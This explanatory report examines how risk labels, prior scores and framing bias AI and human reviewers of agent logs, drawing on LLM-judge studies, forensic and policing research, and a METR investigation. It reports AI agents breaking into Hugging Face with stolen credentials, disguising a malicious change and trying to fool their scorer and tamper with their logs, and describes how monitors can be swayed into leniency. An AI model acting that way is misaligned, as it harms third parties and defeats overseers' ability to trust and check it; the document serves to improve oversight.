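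Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw this information. The average rating fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose average fell by only 0.01. The share of answers that passed the acceptance mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Because the reviewer also read about a revision and an attempt number, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the score.

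In one follow-up, the size of the random prior score hardly affected GPT-4.1's ratings on a creative writing task. Its average rating was 5.00 without the extra information, 4.80 when the instructions mentioned only a revision, and about 4.36 with the full block. A prior score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9. If risk labels worked like this, a reviewer would react to "High" much as it does to "Critical". But on a summarization task, the same model raised its rating by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, so the result may not hold across tasks even for GPT-4.1.

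In Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, the effect was weakest in code review, where ratings fell by an average of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 in the other categories. This offers limited reassurance to people who review coding agents' logs, because the word "VULNERABLE" had large effects on most of the models that Shahriar and colleagues tested. One likely reason for the difference is that "VULNERABLE" directly answers the question the reviewer has to decide, while a prior score of 2.3 is a vague judgement of quality. Shahriar's reviewers could also barely tell flawed code from harmless code, so a hint could sway them more easily. Kapetanovic and colleagues also had only five code-review texts, so they could not measure the effect in that category very precisely.

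In a later test, GPT-4.1 reviewed 441 messages from a company's compliance system that people had already assigned to the correct categories. An older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the older classifier's verdict, but only 11.3% when it did. A second reviewer who sees the first one's mistake may therefore be much less useful as a check.

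The older classifier had been right about the other 219 messages, so the researchers made up a wrong verdict for each. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages it had categorized correctly without a hint, it changed 17, or 10.18%, to the wrong category it had been shown.

Checking these messages is closer to log review than rating creative writing is, because the reviewer was looking for violations in real material. However, the cue described each message rather than its source, and it was only sometimes reassuring. None of the 219 messages was compliant, so a false verdict could either clear a message or name the wrong problem with it, and the 10.18% combines both cases. The random scores in the main experiment were all below the acceptance mark, so that part of the study cannot show whether an undeserved high score has a stronger effect than an undeserved low one.

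### When reassurance has the stronger effect

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) compared reassurance with alarm. They used static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, to produce notes about flawed functions and their fixed versions. For some of the flawed functions, they replaced the true notes with a false assurance that a missing safety check was present. For some of the fixed ones, they added a false alarm that a safety check was missing or did not work. A reviewer could disprove either claim by reading the code. The whole study covered 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

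One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. False alarms unexpectedly improved its reviews of the fixed functions. It correctly cleared 79% of them with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes. The alarm apparently directed it to the right operation, where it found the check that the alarm had said was missing.

Liu and Gao combined the two effects in a single measure:

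asymmetry = increase in "safe" verdicts from false assurances − increase in "vulnerable" verdicts from false alarms

Both increases are measured against true notes about the same operations. A positive asymmetry means that false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did. For deepseek-chat, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by about 11 percentage points, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by about 12, giving an asymmetry of about 0.23. Liu and Gao then tested seven new models from four companies and found an average asymmetry of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). They had written down this prediction before running the new models, but no outside party recorded the date.

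Some of the 11-point fall may come from the loss of a useful warning. The true notes on a flawed function contained a correct warning, and the false version replaced it with a guarantee. True notes about the relevant operations had raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws by about 6 points over no notes, although that gain was not statistically significant.

The result for alarms is also hard to apply to risk labels. If a note says that a check is missing at a particular line, the reviewer can look at that line and find that the note is wrong. A reviewer cannot disprove "Critical in cybersecurity" by reading a log, so the label may create suspicion without prompting the check that cleared these functions. The result for assurances has closer parallels. A log might contain a statement that the user approved an action or that the test environment is sealed, and a reviewer that accepts such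 a statement unchecked could miss a real intrusion. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the statement that the environment had no internet access was false.

The layout of a conversation can also reassure an automated reviewer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ten language models that rated code and computer actions, sometimes including their own. In the ordinary condition, the work appeared in a new conversation as a user's submission. In the others, the model rated the work in the same reply that produced it, or in answer to a follow-up question. The models tended to rate the same work as safer or more correct when the conversation implied that it was theirs.

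Reviewers were worse at telling good work from bad when the work appeared to be their own. In one test on software fixes, models reviewing in a new conversation rated a working fix above a failed one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the review came after a follow-up question and 89% when it came within the same reply, mainly because the models overrated their failures. In another setting, reviewers became five times as likely to approve insecure code that a model had written after reading malicious instructions planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and at 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own. Large shifts toward suspicion were five to ten times rarer than large shifts toward leniency.

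Of these experiments, this one used the material most like an agent's log. It is most relevant to developers who ask an agent to check its own work in the same conversation. The effect was usually much weaker when another model had produced the work, so a test that uses a fixed set of other models' outputs could miss it. Khullar and colleagues did not compare implied authorship with an equally strong alarming cue, so their results show that reassurance can have a strong effect, but not whether that effect is stronger than alarm's.

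The examples in a reviewer's instructions can also make it more lenient. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a small language model decide whether answers to questions about videos were correct. Its instructions contained four worked examples, and the researchers varied how many showed an answer being accepted. When three did, the model accepted 86% of the answers in one test set, while people accepted 56.5%. It wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. When only one did, the model accepted 58%, almost the same as people. A second set of questions gave a similar result.

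If this holds for logs, showing a monitor mostly examples of harmless work could make it pass too much, while showing it mostly dangerous work might not make it too strict. The evidence is thin, because Ahmad and colleagues tested only one model, with eight billion parameters, and one set of examples for each imbalance. The set with more acceptances also had a different mix of questions, although a version with a single example had an effect in the same direction. The researchers suggest that the model already leaned towards acceptance, so examples of rejection first had to overcome this tendency. But with balanced examples, it accepted about 55% of the answers in the first test set, which is no more than people did.

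The experiment by Shahriar and colleagues offers less support for a general rule, because it compared each version of a cue with neutral instructions. The reminder that false alarms cause delays reduced recall by an average of 25 points, while the warning about a breach left it almost unchanged. But when the researchers changed the task itself, recall rose by 16 points if they asked models to look for violations of coding guidelines and fell by only about 4 if they asked models to verify compliance.

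The effect of the earlier verdict had no consistent pattern across models either. "SAFE" had the larger effect on Qwen3 Coder and the two LLaMA models, while "VULNERABLE" had the larger effect on DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With neutral instructions, Claude flagged 63% of harmless functions. "SAFE" lowered that false positive rate by 12 percentage points, and "VULNERABLE" raised it by 20.

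### Why the findings differ

The clearest disagreement about alarming cues is between Shahriar and colleagues and Liu and Gao, who took their C and C++ functions from the same collection. In the first study, an alarming verdict usually produced more false positives, while in the second, false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Shahriar and colleagues labeled a whole function "VULNERABLE" without giving a reason, whereas Liu and Gao's notes made specific claims about particular operations, which gave the reviewers something to check. Shahriar and colleagues also told the models to return a verdict and a ten-word explanation without writing out their thinking. Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning about the code, which gave their reviewers a reason to check the claims.

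A risk label on a system is more like the bare verdict, because it doesn't point to anything in the log. A flag that quotes a suspicious command is more like Liu and Gao's alarms. The label might therefore make a reviewer more suspicious, while the detailed flag might help the same reviewer find an innocent explanation. Testing this would require varying the label and the detail separately, which neither study did.

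The studies also seem to disagree about whether explicitly naming the author in the instructions matters. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote insecure code, without implying it through the conversation, typically changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of 10. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that such statements alone could shift scores. Ten models rated selections of story ideas from 1 to 7. All the ideas came from a shared list, so no model's writing style could give it away. The researchers described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not that was true. All ten models gave higher scores to the selections described as their own, which averaged about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for the others.

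These findings conflict less than they seem to, since a difference of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range and half a point out of 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues considered their effect small because implied authorship had a much larger one, while Chae and colleagues considered theirs important because nothing else about the selections had changed. Judging story ideas is also more a matter of taste than judging code security, so a label may have influenced the story score more easily.

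Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found a small effect in the other direction. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on political, social and health topics, under ten descriptions of the source, producing 192,000 ratings. When the instructions told a model that it had written a statement itself, average agreement fell slightly for three of the four models, but generally stayed above 85%. Average agreement was already above 90% when no source was given, which left little room for it to rise and may explain why there was no increase like the one Chae and colleagues found.

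Descriptions of human authors had larger effects, especially when they were relevant to the topic. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 percentage points overall, but by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the author changed from "a person" to "a person from China", and its reasoning referred to views expected of a Chinese author. By analogy, a cybersecurity label might have little effect on the review of a log about formatting a spreadsheet but a large effect on the review of a log with unexplained network requests. An average over all of a system's work could hide this difference.

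How often a reviewer already flags things also limits how much a cue can change its judgments. In the study by Liu and Gao, the model qwen-plus called 77% of functions vulnerable even with true notes, and false assurances barely reduced the number of flaws it found. A reviewer that flags almost everything can't flag much more, so an alarming cue can appear harmless. Their measure of asymmetry reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

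Log monitors in real use usually flag very few tasks. OpenAI's monitor gave serious flags to only 0.063% of Astra's coding tasks, while the strictest of the eight models that Shahriar and colleagues tested flagged 28% of harmless functions under neutral instructions. With so few false alarms to begin with, a reassuring label could hardly reduce them, though it could still cause the monitor to miss real dangers. An alarming label could add many false alarms, because nearly all harmless logs are currently unflagged. If it raised the share of tasks with serious flags by one percentage point, a change too small for most of these experiments to detect reliably, the monitor would raise about 17 times as many serious flags as before.

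## What risk labels do to human reviewers

Nobody appears to have tested whether people judge an agent's log differently after hearing that the system is dangerous. The nearest experiments on AI use a milder label. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that people rated news headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". But "AI-generated" indicates a headline's origin rather than any danger, and rating headlines is much simpler than reading a log.

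The evidence is better for fingerprint examiners, clinicians and police officers, who also have to interpret ambiguous material after someone has told them what to expect.

### Fingerprint examiners and their own past cases

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners on their own old cases. The examiners, who averaged 17 years' experience, had agreed to be tested sometime in the next 12 months but didn't know when. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in a real investigation in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

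A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair of prints and described it as the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an error that led to the arrest of an innocent man. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore this background. One called the prints a match again, three called them a definite non-match, and one decided they contained too little information to reach a conclusion.

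Five people are too few to show how common the effect is. The 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from 28% to 99%. Dror and colleagues reply that the result would be serious even if another 45 examiners had all been unaffected by the story.

The study also had no comparison group of examiners who judged their old prints again without the Madrid story. This matters because examiners sometimes contradict themselves on the same prints (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013). Still, ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation for a result this large. If each examiner had a one in five chance of changing a verdict through inconsistency alone, the chance of at least four of the five doing so would be less than 1%.

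The Madrid story is a much stronger cue than a risk label because it concerned the specific prints the examiners were comparing. For a log reviewer, the closest equivalent would be hearing that a colleague had flagged the same log by mistake. The label "Critical in cybersecurity" isn't about any particular log, so it would probably change fewer verdicts.

### Clinicians and patients

In an experiment published in 1974, Langer and Abelson showed clinicians a videotaped interview with a man who had recently applied for a job. Half the clinicians heard that he was a job applicant and half that he was a patient. In a questionnaire afterward, clinicians from the analytic tradition described him as significantly more disturbed when they thought he was a patient. Behavioral therapists described him as fairly well adjusted under either label.

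Behavior therapy concentrates on what a person does, while analytic therapy looks for hidden conflicts. If that explains the difference between the two groups, a label should affect log reviewers less when they have to say what an agent did than when they have to say what it was trying to achieve. But Langer and Abelson did not randomly assign clinicians to a school of thought, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

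Langer and Abelson describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told interviewers, before a simulated job interview, that the candidate was warm or cold. The interviews lasted 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The description affected the interviewers' ratings, but the length of the interview made no significant difference. Reading more of a log may therefore not be enough to correct a first impression created by a label.

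The most famous study of psychiatric labels is weaker evidence. The psychologist David Rosenhan reported in 1973 that healthy volunteers had been admitted to psychiatric hospitals after claiming to hear voices, and that staff then interpreted their normal behavior as illness. The journalist Susannah Cahalan reported in *The Great Pretender* (2019) that she could not trace most of the volunteers and that hospital records contradicted Rosenhan's account of his own admission.

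A later medical experiment resembles log review more closely because its participants read a written record. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O’Conor and colleagues (2018) gave 413 medical students and residents a chart note written in either neutral or stigmatizing language. Both versions were about the same hypothetical patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease. In the neutral version, his girlfriend would need to go home soon, while in the stigmatizing version she was "lying on the bed with shoes on" and asking for a bus token.

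Readers of the stigmatizing note formed more negative opinions of the patient and chose to treat his pain less aggressively. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* reports that this happened even when readers recognized the language as stigmatizing.

The explanation attached to a flagged log can be as loaded as the risk label. "The agent evaded network controls" and "the agent downloaded the package from a second server" may describe the same action. Removing the word "Critical" from a case file would do little good if the first description stayed in.

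### Police officers and dispatch messages

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, tested how warnings affect police officers. His sample was 306 active officers from 18 agencies, according to Inlander's *Study*. Each officer stood with a laser pistol in front of a screen and heard a dispatcher report a possible trespasser looking into the windows of a house. About a third heard nothing more. The others heard an update saying either that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone.

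A video then showed the man with his hand in his jacket pocket. He quickly pulled out either a phone or a handgun and pointed it at the officer. The table's phone results come from *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a summary by Taylor's university, and its gun results come from Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

| Dispatcher's update | Shot the man with a phone | Shot the man with a gun |
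|---|---|---|
| "Appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| None | 28% | 100% |
| "Appeared to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

The false warning more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man holding a phone. It could not increase the share who shot a man holding a gun, because every officer did so even without the warning. For the same reason, the results can't show whether the warning affected officers' ability to tell a gun from a phone.

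The reassuring update had an effect of similar size. By the earlier formulas, the warning lowered the threshold for shooting by about 0.9 standard deviations and the reassurance raised it by about 1.0. Each percentage in the phone column comes from only about 50 officers, so the difference between those figures means little. The result does not support the idea that people respond more strongly to alarm than to reassurance, or the reverse.

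Reassurance may also have slowed officers' reactions, which the percentages do not measure. Taylor noticed that officers who expected a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun, though Police1 describes this as an informal observation. A log reviewer who believes that a test environment is sealed might likewise recognize an intrusion too late to stop it.

The officers seem to have treated both updates as information about what the man was holding, which was partly reasonable because a report of a gun usually makes a gun more likely. Taylor argues that they were not simply protecting themselves. If they had been, they would still have shot readily after hearing about a phone, since dispatchers can be wrong.

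Like the Madrid story, the dispatcher's update was about the case at hand, so it is a stronger cue than a risk label. The officers also had only moments to decide, and Taylor mainly recommends giving them more time. A log reviewer usually has more time already, but the fingerprint examiners did too, and the Madrid story still influenced their judgments.

A dispatcher's priority code is more like a capability level, because it classifies the call without describing what the suspect is doing. Gillooly (2019) argues that a high-priority code leads officers to expect danger before they arrive. Her example is the arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr., who was trying to unjam his own front door when an officer came to investigate a possible break-in. We can't tell from this case how the officer would have behaved after a calmer message.

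### A head start or a distorted reading

A warning could make a person more suspicious before they see any evidence, or it could change how they interpret each piece of evidence. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) used a mathematical model to separate these effects in a study of race and police shootings. The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence. Evidence for shooting raises the total, evidence against lowers it, and the person decides when the total reaches an upper or lower limit.

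A prior bias moves a person's starting point closer to one decision, while a biased reading changes how far each piece of evidence moves them, on average. These biases affect the speed of decisions differently, which makes it possible to tell them apart. In the study, when participants had no advance information, a target's race affected how untrained civilians read the evidence. Among police officers, it affected only the starting point, and their final decisions showed no racial bias. When participants learned the target's race in advance, the racial bias disappeared in both groups, so advance information does not always increase bias.

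In log review, a head start is like using the label once, as Bayes' rule recommends, while a distorted reading is like counting it again with every entry. The table, calculated from the same kind of model with invented settings, shows how this difference affects the chance that a reviewer wrongly calls a harmless log dangerous.

| Effect of the label | Reviewer demands little evidence | Reviewer demands twice as much |
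|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 2% |
| Head start towards "dangerous" | 36% | 5% |
| Harmless evidence counts half as much | 27% | 12% |

If a risk label only gives the reviewer a head start toward flagging a log, requiring more evidence before a verdict nearly removes the effect. If the label distorts how the reviewer reads the evidence, false alarms remain much more common, because the reviewer undervalues the additional evidence too. If the distortion is strong enough to make ordinary entries look incriminating, reading more would make the reviewer increasingly sure of the wrong answer. Nobody has fitted a model of these effects to log reviewers, but a developer could start by recording how long each verdict takes.

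### Which conditions hold in log review

Labels seem to matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. Dror and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which emotional background information made students more likely to see a match between unclear fingerprints but hardly affected their judgement of clear ones. In Taylor's study, all the officers shot the man with the gun, whatever they had heard. A log of an agent trying a second server is ambiguous, while a log of a malicious package running on other people's machines is clear. Most of the risk of bias should therefore come in reviews of borderline logs, which are the ones developers send to people.

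Log reviewers often learn the system's name before they read the logs, since it may appear at the top of the case file. The examiners, clinicians and police officers in the experiments also heard the label or story before they judged the evidence. None of those experiments had a comparison group that heard it afterwards, so they can't show how much the timing matters.

They did not vary feedback either. People probably correct a bias more easily when they learn about their mistakes, but fingerprint examiners seldom learn about theirs. Dror and colleagues point out that the FBI's error in the Madrid case was discovered only because of exceptional circumstances.

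Log reviewers get more feedback on their false alarms than on their misses. An investigator may soon explain the mistake when a reviewer flags a harmless log, but if the reviewer passes a dangerous one, nobody may find out until the damage appears elsewhere. The agency that runs the Medicare portal, for example, heard about that break-in almost three months later. This imbalance gives reviewers a reason to flag less over time, which would counteract the effect of an alarming label.

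### Missed dangers and tired reviewers

People often overlook things they rarely find. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Dangerous logs may be even rarer. If log reviewers behave like those searchers, their more common mistake could be to pass a dangerous log after hundreds of harmless ones, rather than to judge a harmless one dangerous.

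A risk label might lead a reviewer to search longer, because they expect to find something. This benefit depends on the label distinguishing some logs from others. A reviewer who handles only Astra's logs sees "Critical" on every file, and after a few weeks the word may have little effect on how they search.

False alarms can make the label lose its effect on reviewers faster. In the invented label-swap test, the label lowered an automated reviewer's threshold for flagging logs. The reviewer caught 85 dangerous logs instead of 70, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. If a person checks these flags in random order, the chance that the first 100 are all false is about 50% without the label and about 68% with it.

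In experiments on alarms in the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss and his colleagues found that most people responded to an alarm about as often as it had proved true. A person who treated log flags this way would ignore nearly all of them.

Even mild fatigue among human reviewers could cancel the label's benefit. Without the label, the automated reviewer flags 70 dangerous logs, and people find 63 of them if they recognize 90%. With the label, it flags 85, but people will still find fewer than 63 if the extra false alarms push their recognition rate below 74%. The developer would then do twice the work and find fewer dangerous logs.

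### METR's reading of the Hugging Face logs

The attack on Hugging Face is a real case in which people read agents' logs knowing that the agents had done something serious. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

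The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which an agent must use a specified security flaw to reach hidden text, called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve that way. About 1,200 agents used a shared software store as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 logs, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 logs, some of them already in the first set, which it had found by searching for the message board's address. To check whether the collection was nearly complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and was able to attribute 99 of them to agents in the collection.

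The wider search gave a fuller account of the attack but no comparison with ordinary behavior, because every log in the second set came from an agent that had come across the board. A reviewer can't calculate a false positive rate from logs chosen this way.

Most logs were extremely long, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them and checked selected passages themselves. Sol's summaries tended to be too charitable. In one log, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as something harmless. Sol's report did not make the deception clear. When METR asked for a second review, another copy suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

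Knowing about the attack did not make Sol uniformly suspicious. One possible reason is that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, as METR observed. Another is that about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol, and language models can be lenient towards work that appears to be their own. METR noticed no deliberate deception by Sol but could not rule it out.

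The investigators may also have had an incentive to be lenient. METR acknowledges that it knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions.

Motive was the hardest thing to judge. The Decoder had summarized OpenAI's early account as a break-in "to steal solutions for a cybersecurity benchmark". METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. They could already generate the correct flag for any task, so stolen answers would have been of limited use. But they believed the scorer would read their logs and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they were looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

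This reading depends on events two days before the attack began. Someone who read only the part of a log that concerned Hugging Face could easily have mistaken it for a search for answers. METR's evidence is also less clear-cut than its conclusion. Sol examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' logs in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or logs as the main motive for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate.

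Other counts depended heavily on the criteria Sol used. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own logs. Earlier searches found around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. A label that made a reviewer slightly more willing to see tampering could change such a count considerably.

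We can't tell from METR's conclusion about motive whether knowing about the attack biased its investigators. They rejected the simplest explanation of theft, but the motive they found instead, trying to deceive a scorer, is hardly more innocent. To check for bias, other people would have had to read the same logs without knowing about the attack, along with logs from agents that never found the message board. There should have been plenty of those agents, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands on the test.

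## Procedures that reduce the effect, and what they cost

METR's investigators could not avoid knowing about the attack on Hugging Face. A developer handling routine flags has more control because it decides what goes into the case file and when reviewers see it. Researchers have tried several such controls on language models, and forensic laboratories have tried others on people. Most of this work dealt with earlier scores, tool reports or details of a criminal case, so it is indirect evidence about risk labels.

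### Removing the label

The simplest procedure is to delete the label before anyone reads the log. A developer could do this in four steps:

1. Delete the fields that give the model's name, its risk level, the account's risk level and any earlier score or verdict.
2. Search the text for the same information. A system's name may appear in its instructions, in file paths or in a message addressed to it. Replace it with "the agent", because reviewers would soon learn the reputation of a fixed code name.
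3. Keep the task-relevant facts, such as the agent's permissions and the state of the network.
4. Ask people or a language model to guess which system wrote a sample of the stripped logs. If they do better than chance, identifying traces remain.

A reviewer may recognize a system from traces that are hard to remove, such as its tools, the length of its tasks or its writing style. The language models that ranked medical answers probably did so. Rewriting each log in neutral terms would hide the style but could also hide evidence, as it did with some of the split payments in the bank-transfer experiment.

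The best evidence for removing the label comes from Kapetanovic and colleagues' study of compliance messages. GPT-4.1 corrected nearly twice as many of an older classifier's errors when it could not see the classifier's verdicts. But all the verdicts in that study were wrong, so it does not measure what a reviewer loses when the hidden verdict is right.

When Liu and Gao removed accurate assurances from the notes on flawed functions, the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found fell by 10 percentage points. Removing false assurances didn't help it. A risk label is less specific than those notes, so hiding it would probably cause a smaller drop in detection.

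Software can enforce the rule for human reviewers. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes an office whose fingerprint database shows examiners nothing about a case except its number. A third examiner knows nothing about the first two examinations. A log-review tool could similarly hide the model's name until the reviewer submits a verdict.

### Telling the reviewer to ignore it

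A developer that has to leave the label in the file might tell the reviewer to disregard it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this by telling GPT-4.1 not to let earlier scores, attempt numbers or revision notes influence its judgement. Separately, they asked it to reason step by step and assess each criterion with evidence before giving a score.

They ran both versions on one summarization answer and on the 219 compliance messages for which they had made up a wrong earlier verdict. The table shows how GPT-4.1's judgments changed when it could see the earlier score or verdict.

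| Instructions | Change in score (scale of 0 to 5) | Change in accuracy on compliance messages | Correct verdicts changed to the suggested error | Extra text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.429 | −7.76 points | 17 of 167 | – |
| With warning | −0.457 | 0.00 points | 7 of 163 | 6% |
| Step by step | −0.633 | −5.48 points | 20 of 149 | 18% |

The scores still shifted with the warning, but the estimated loss of accuracy on the compliance messages disappeared. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy result runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so the warning may not have removed the loss completely. Some of the effect also remained on the 222 messages that the older classifier had got wrong. With the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of these errors when it could not see the old verdict and 22.5% when it could.

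The warning raised GPT-4.1's average rating from 3.82 to 4.04 when the model saw a prior score and from 4.25 to 4.50 when it didn't, so the gap between the two conditions hardly changed. Without the second comparison, a developer could easily mistake the general increase for a reduction in the prior score's effect. Tests of a warning about risk labels should therefore include logs without a label.

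Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help in either test. It increased the shift in scores, and although accuracy on the compliance messages fell slightly less, that difference could be due to chance. Even with no false verdict in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on those messages from 76% to 68%.

People also struggle to ignore information when asked to. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) calls the belief that willpower can remove a bias an illusion of control, and warns that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. In the Madrid experiment, background information influenced most of the fingerprint examiners even though they had been told to ignore it.

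A warning takes little effort to add, so it is worth trying on an automated reviewer when the label has to stay in the file. The developer should test it on its own monitor first, since the same sentence affected one model differently on two tasks.

### Checking claims in a separate call

Case files also contain claims a reviewer could check, such as "the user approved this deletion". Liu and Gao used a separate model call to compare each claim in the notes with the code. They then used a second call to review the function, with the confirmed claims in one list and the contradicted claims in another.

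The method was developed on one set of functions and tested once on 300 new pairs. With false assurances in the notes, deepseek-chat found 66% of the flawed functions instead of 54%, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. A second model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could be due to chance.

Liu and Gao's best instruction had looked even more effective at first. When they reworded assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat's detection of flawed functions rose from 64% to 82%. On new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant. They had chosen this wording from four options using the same functions they measured it on, and the top score in such a comparison is often partly due to chance. A developer comparing several versions of a monitor's instructions should test the chosen version on logs that weren't used to choose it.

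The separate call probably helped because it made the model check the claims. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked deepseek-chat to check each one, it disproved 76% of the false assurances, almost the same share as for false alarms. Printing the relevant line of code beside each claim had no such effect, even when the line contradicted the claim.

Checking can also discard real warnings. The same model rejected 45% of the true concerns in the notes. This did not lower its accuracy in the final test, but the share of flaws that qwen-plus found with true notes fell by about 5 points, which could also be due to chance.

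The method doubles the number of calls, although a developer could limit it to flagged logs, which would add 1,089 calls in the invented example of 100,000 logs. Checking some claims requires evidence from outside the log. For example, a checker would have needed network records to test the claim that Anthropic's test environment was sealed. The method also can't test a risk label, so it can't replace hiding the label.

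### Balancing the examples

If a monitor's instructions contain worked examples, the developer can choose how many show each verdict. The model that Ahmad and colleagues tested became too lenient when most of its examples showed an accepted answer. When half or a quarter of the examples did, the model's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate in both test sets.

Balancing the examples takes almost no extra work, but it corrected only the overall acceptance rate. The model still disagreed with people on about 30% to 41% of individual answers, and the overall rate came out right because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections happened to be about equally common. Results also depend on which examples are used, even when they are balanced, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four different sets.

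People accepted a little over half of the answers in that study, so balanced examples roughly matched the true mix. Dangerous logs are far rarer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a log monitor should be given equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples or a mix closer to the base rate. A developer should at least avoid taking all the dangerous examples from one system, because the monitor might then treat that system's style as a sign of danger.

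### Sequential unmasking

In sequential unmasking, a reviewer records a verdict on the evidence alone, then sees the context and records any change. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the original version for forensic examiners. A fingerprint examiner documents the features of the crime-scene mark before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise that first analysis only within limits, and must document every revision.

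Dror and Kukucka proposed an expanded version in 2021 that applies to other kinds of expert work. Under this version, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should examine the evidence first and then other information, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For a log, that suggests showing the log itself first, then the agent's permissions and the state of the network, then any earlier scores, and the risk label last.

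Liu and Gao had an automated reviewer, deepseek-chat, judge each function without notes, then reconsider its verdict with them. In development tests, this raised its accuracy with true notes by 5 points. When the notes contained false assurances, it raised the share of flawed functions caught by about 5 points, which Liu and Gao considered little protection. They did not repeat the test on new functions.

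Reviewers who have already given a verdict can apparently still be swayed by what they see next. The main benefit of unmasking may be the record it leaves. If the first verdict stays on file, whoever acts on the case can see what the reviewer concluded from the log alone and what changed after the reviewer saw the label.

*Decision-making at the crime scene*, a literature review, finds it unclear how investigators could apply the expanded method at crime scenes. The method should be easier to apply to log review, because software can release a case file in stages. The main drawback is the extra time it takes reviewers, who must give at least two verdicts on every log.

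### Evidence line-ups

An evidence line-up works like a police line-up. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with several others, without knowing which is the suspect's and which are "fillers" from people known to be innocent. Background information about the suspect then can't bias the examiner toward any particular print, and if the examiner chooses a filler, it reveals a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed.

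In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested line-ups on 347 briefly trained undergraduates. Some students compared each crime-scene print with the suspect's print alone, and others compared it with the suspect's print and three fillers.

| | Suspect's print alone | Line-up of four prints |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly matched a guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
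| Wrongly matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |

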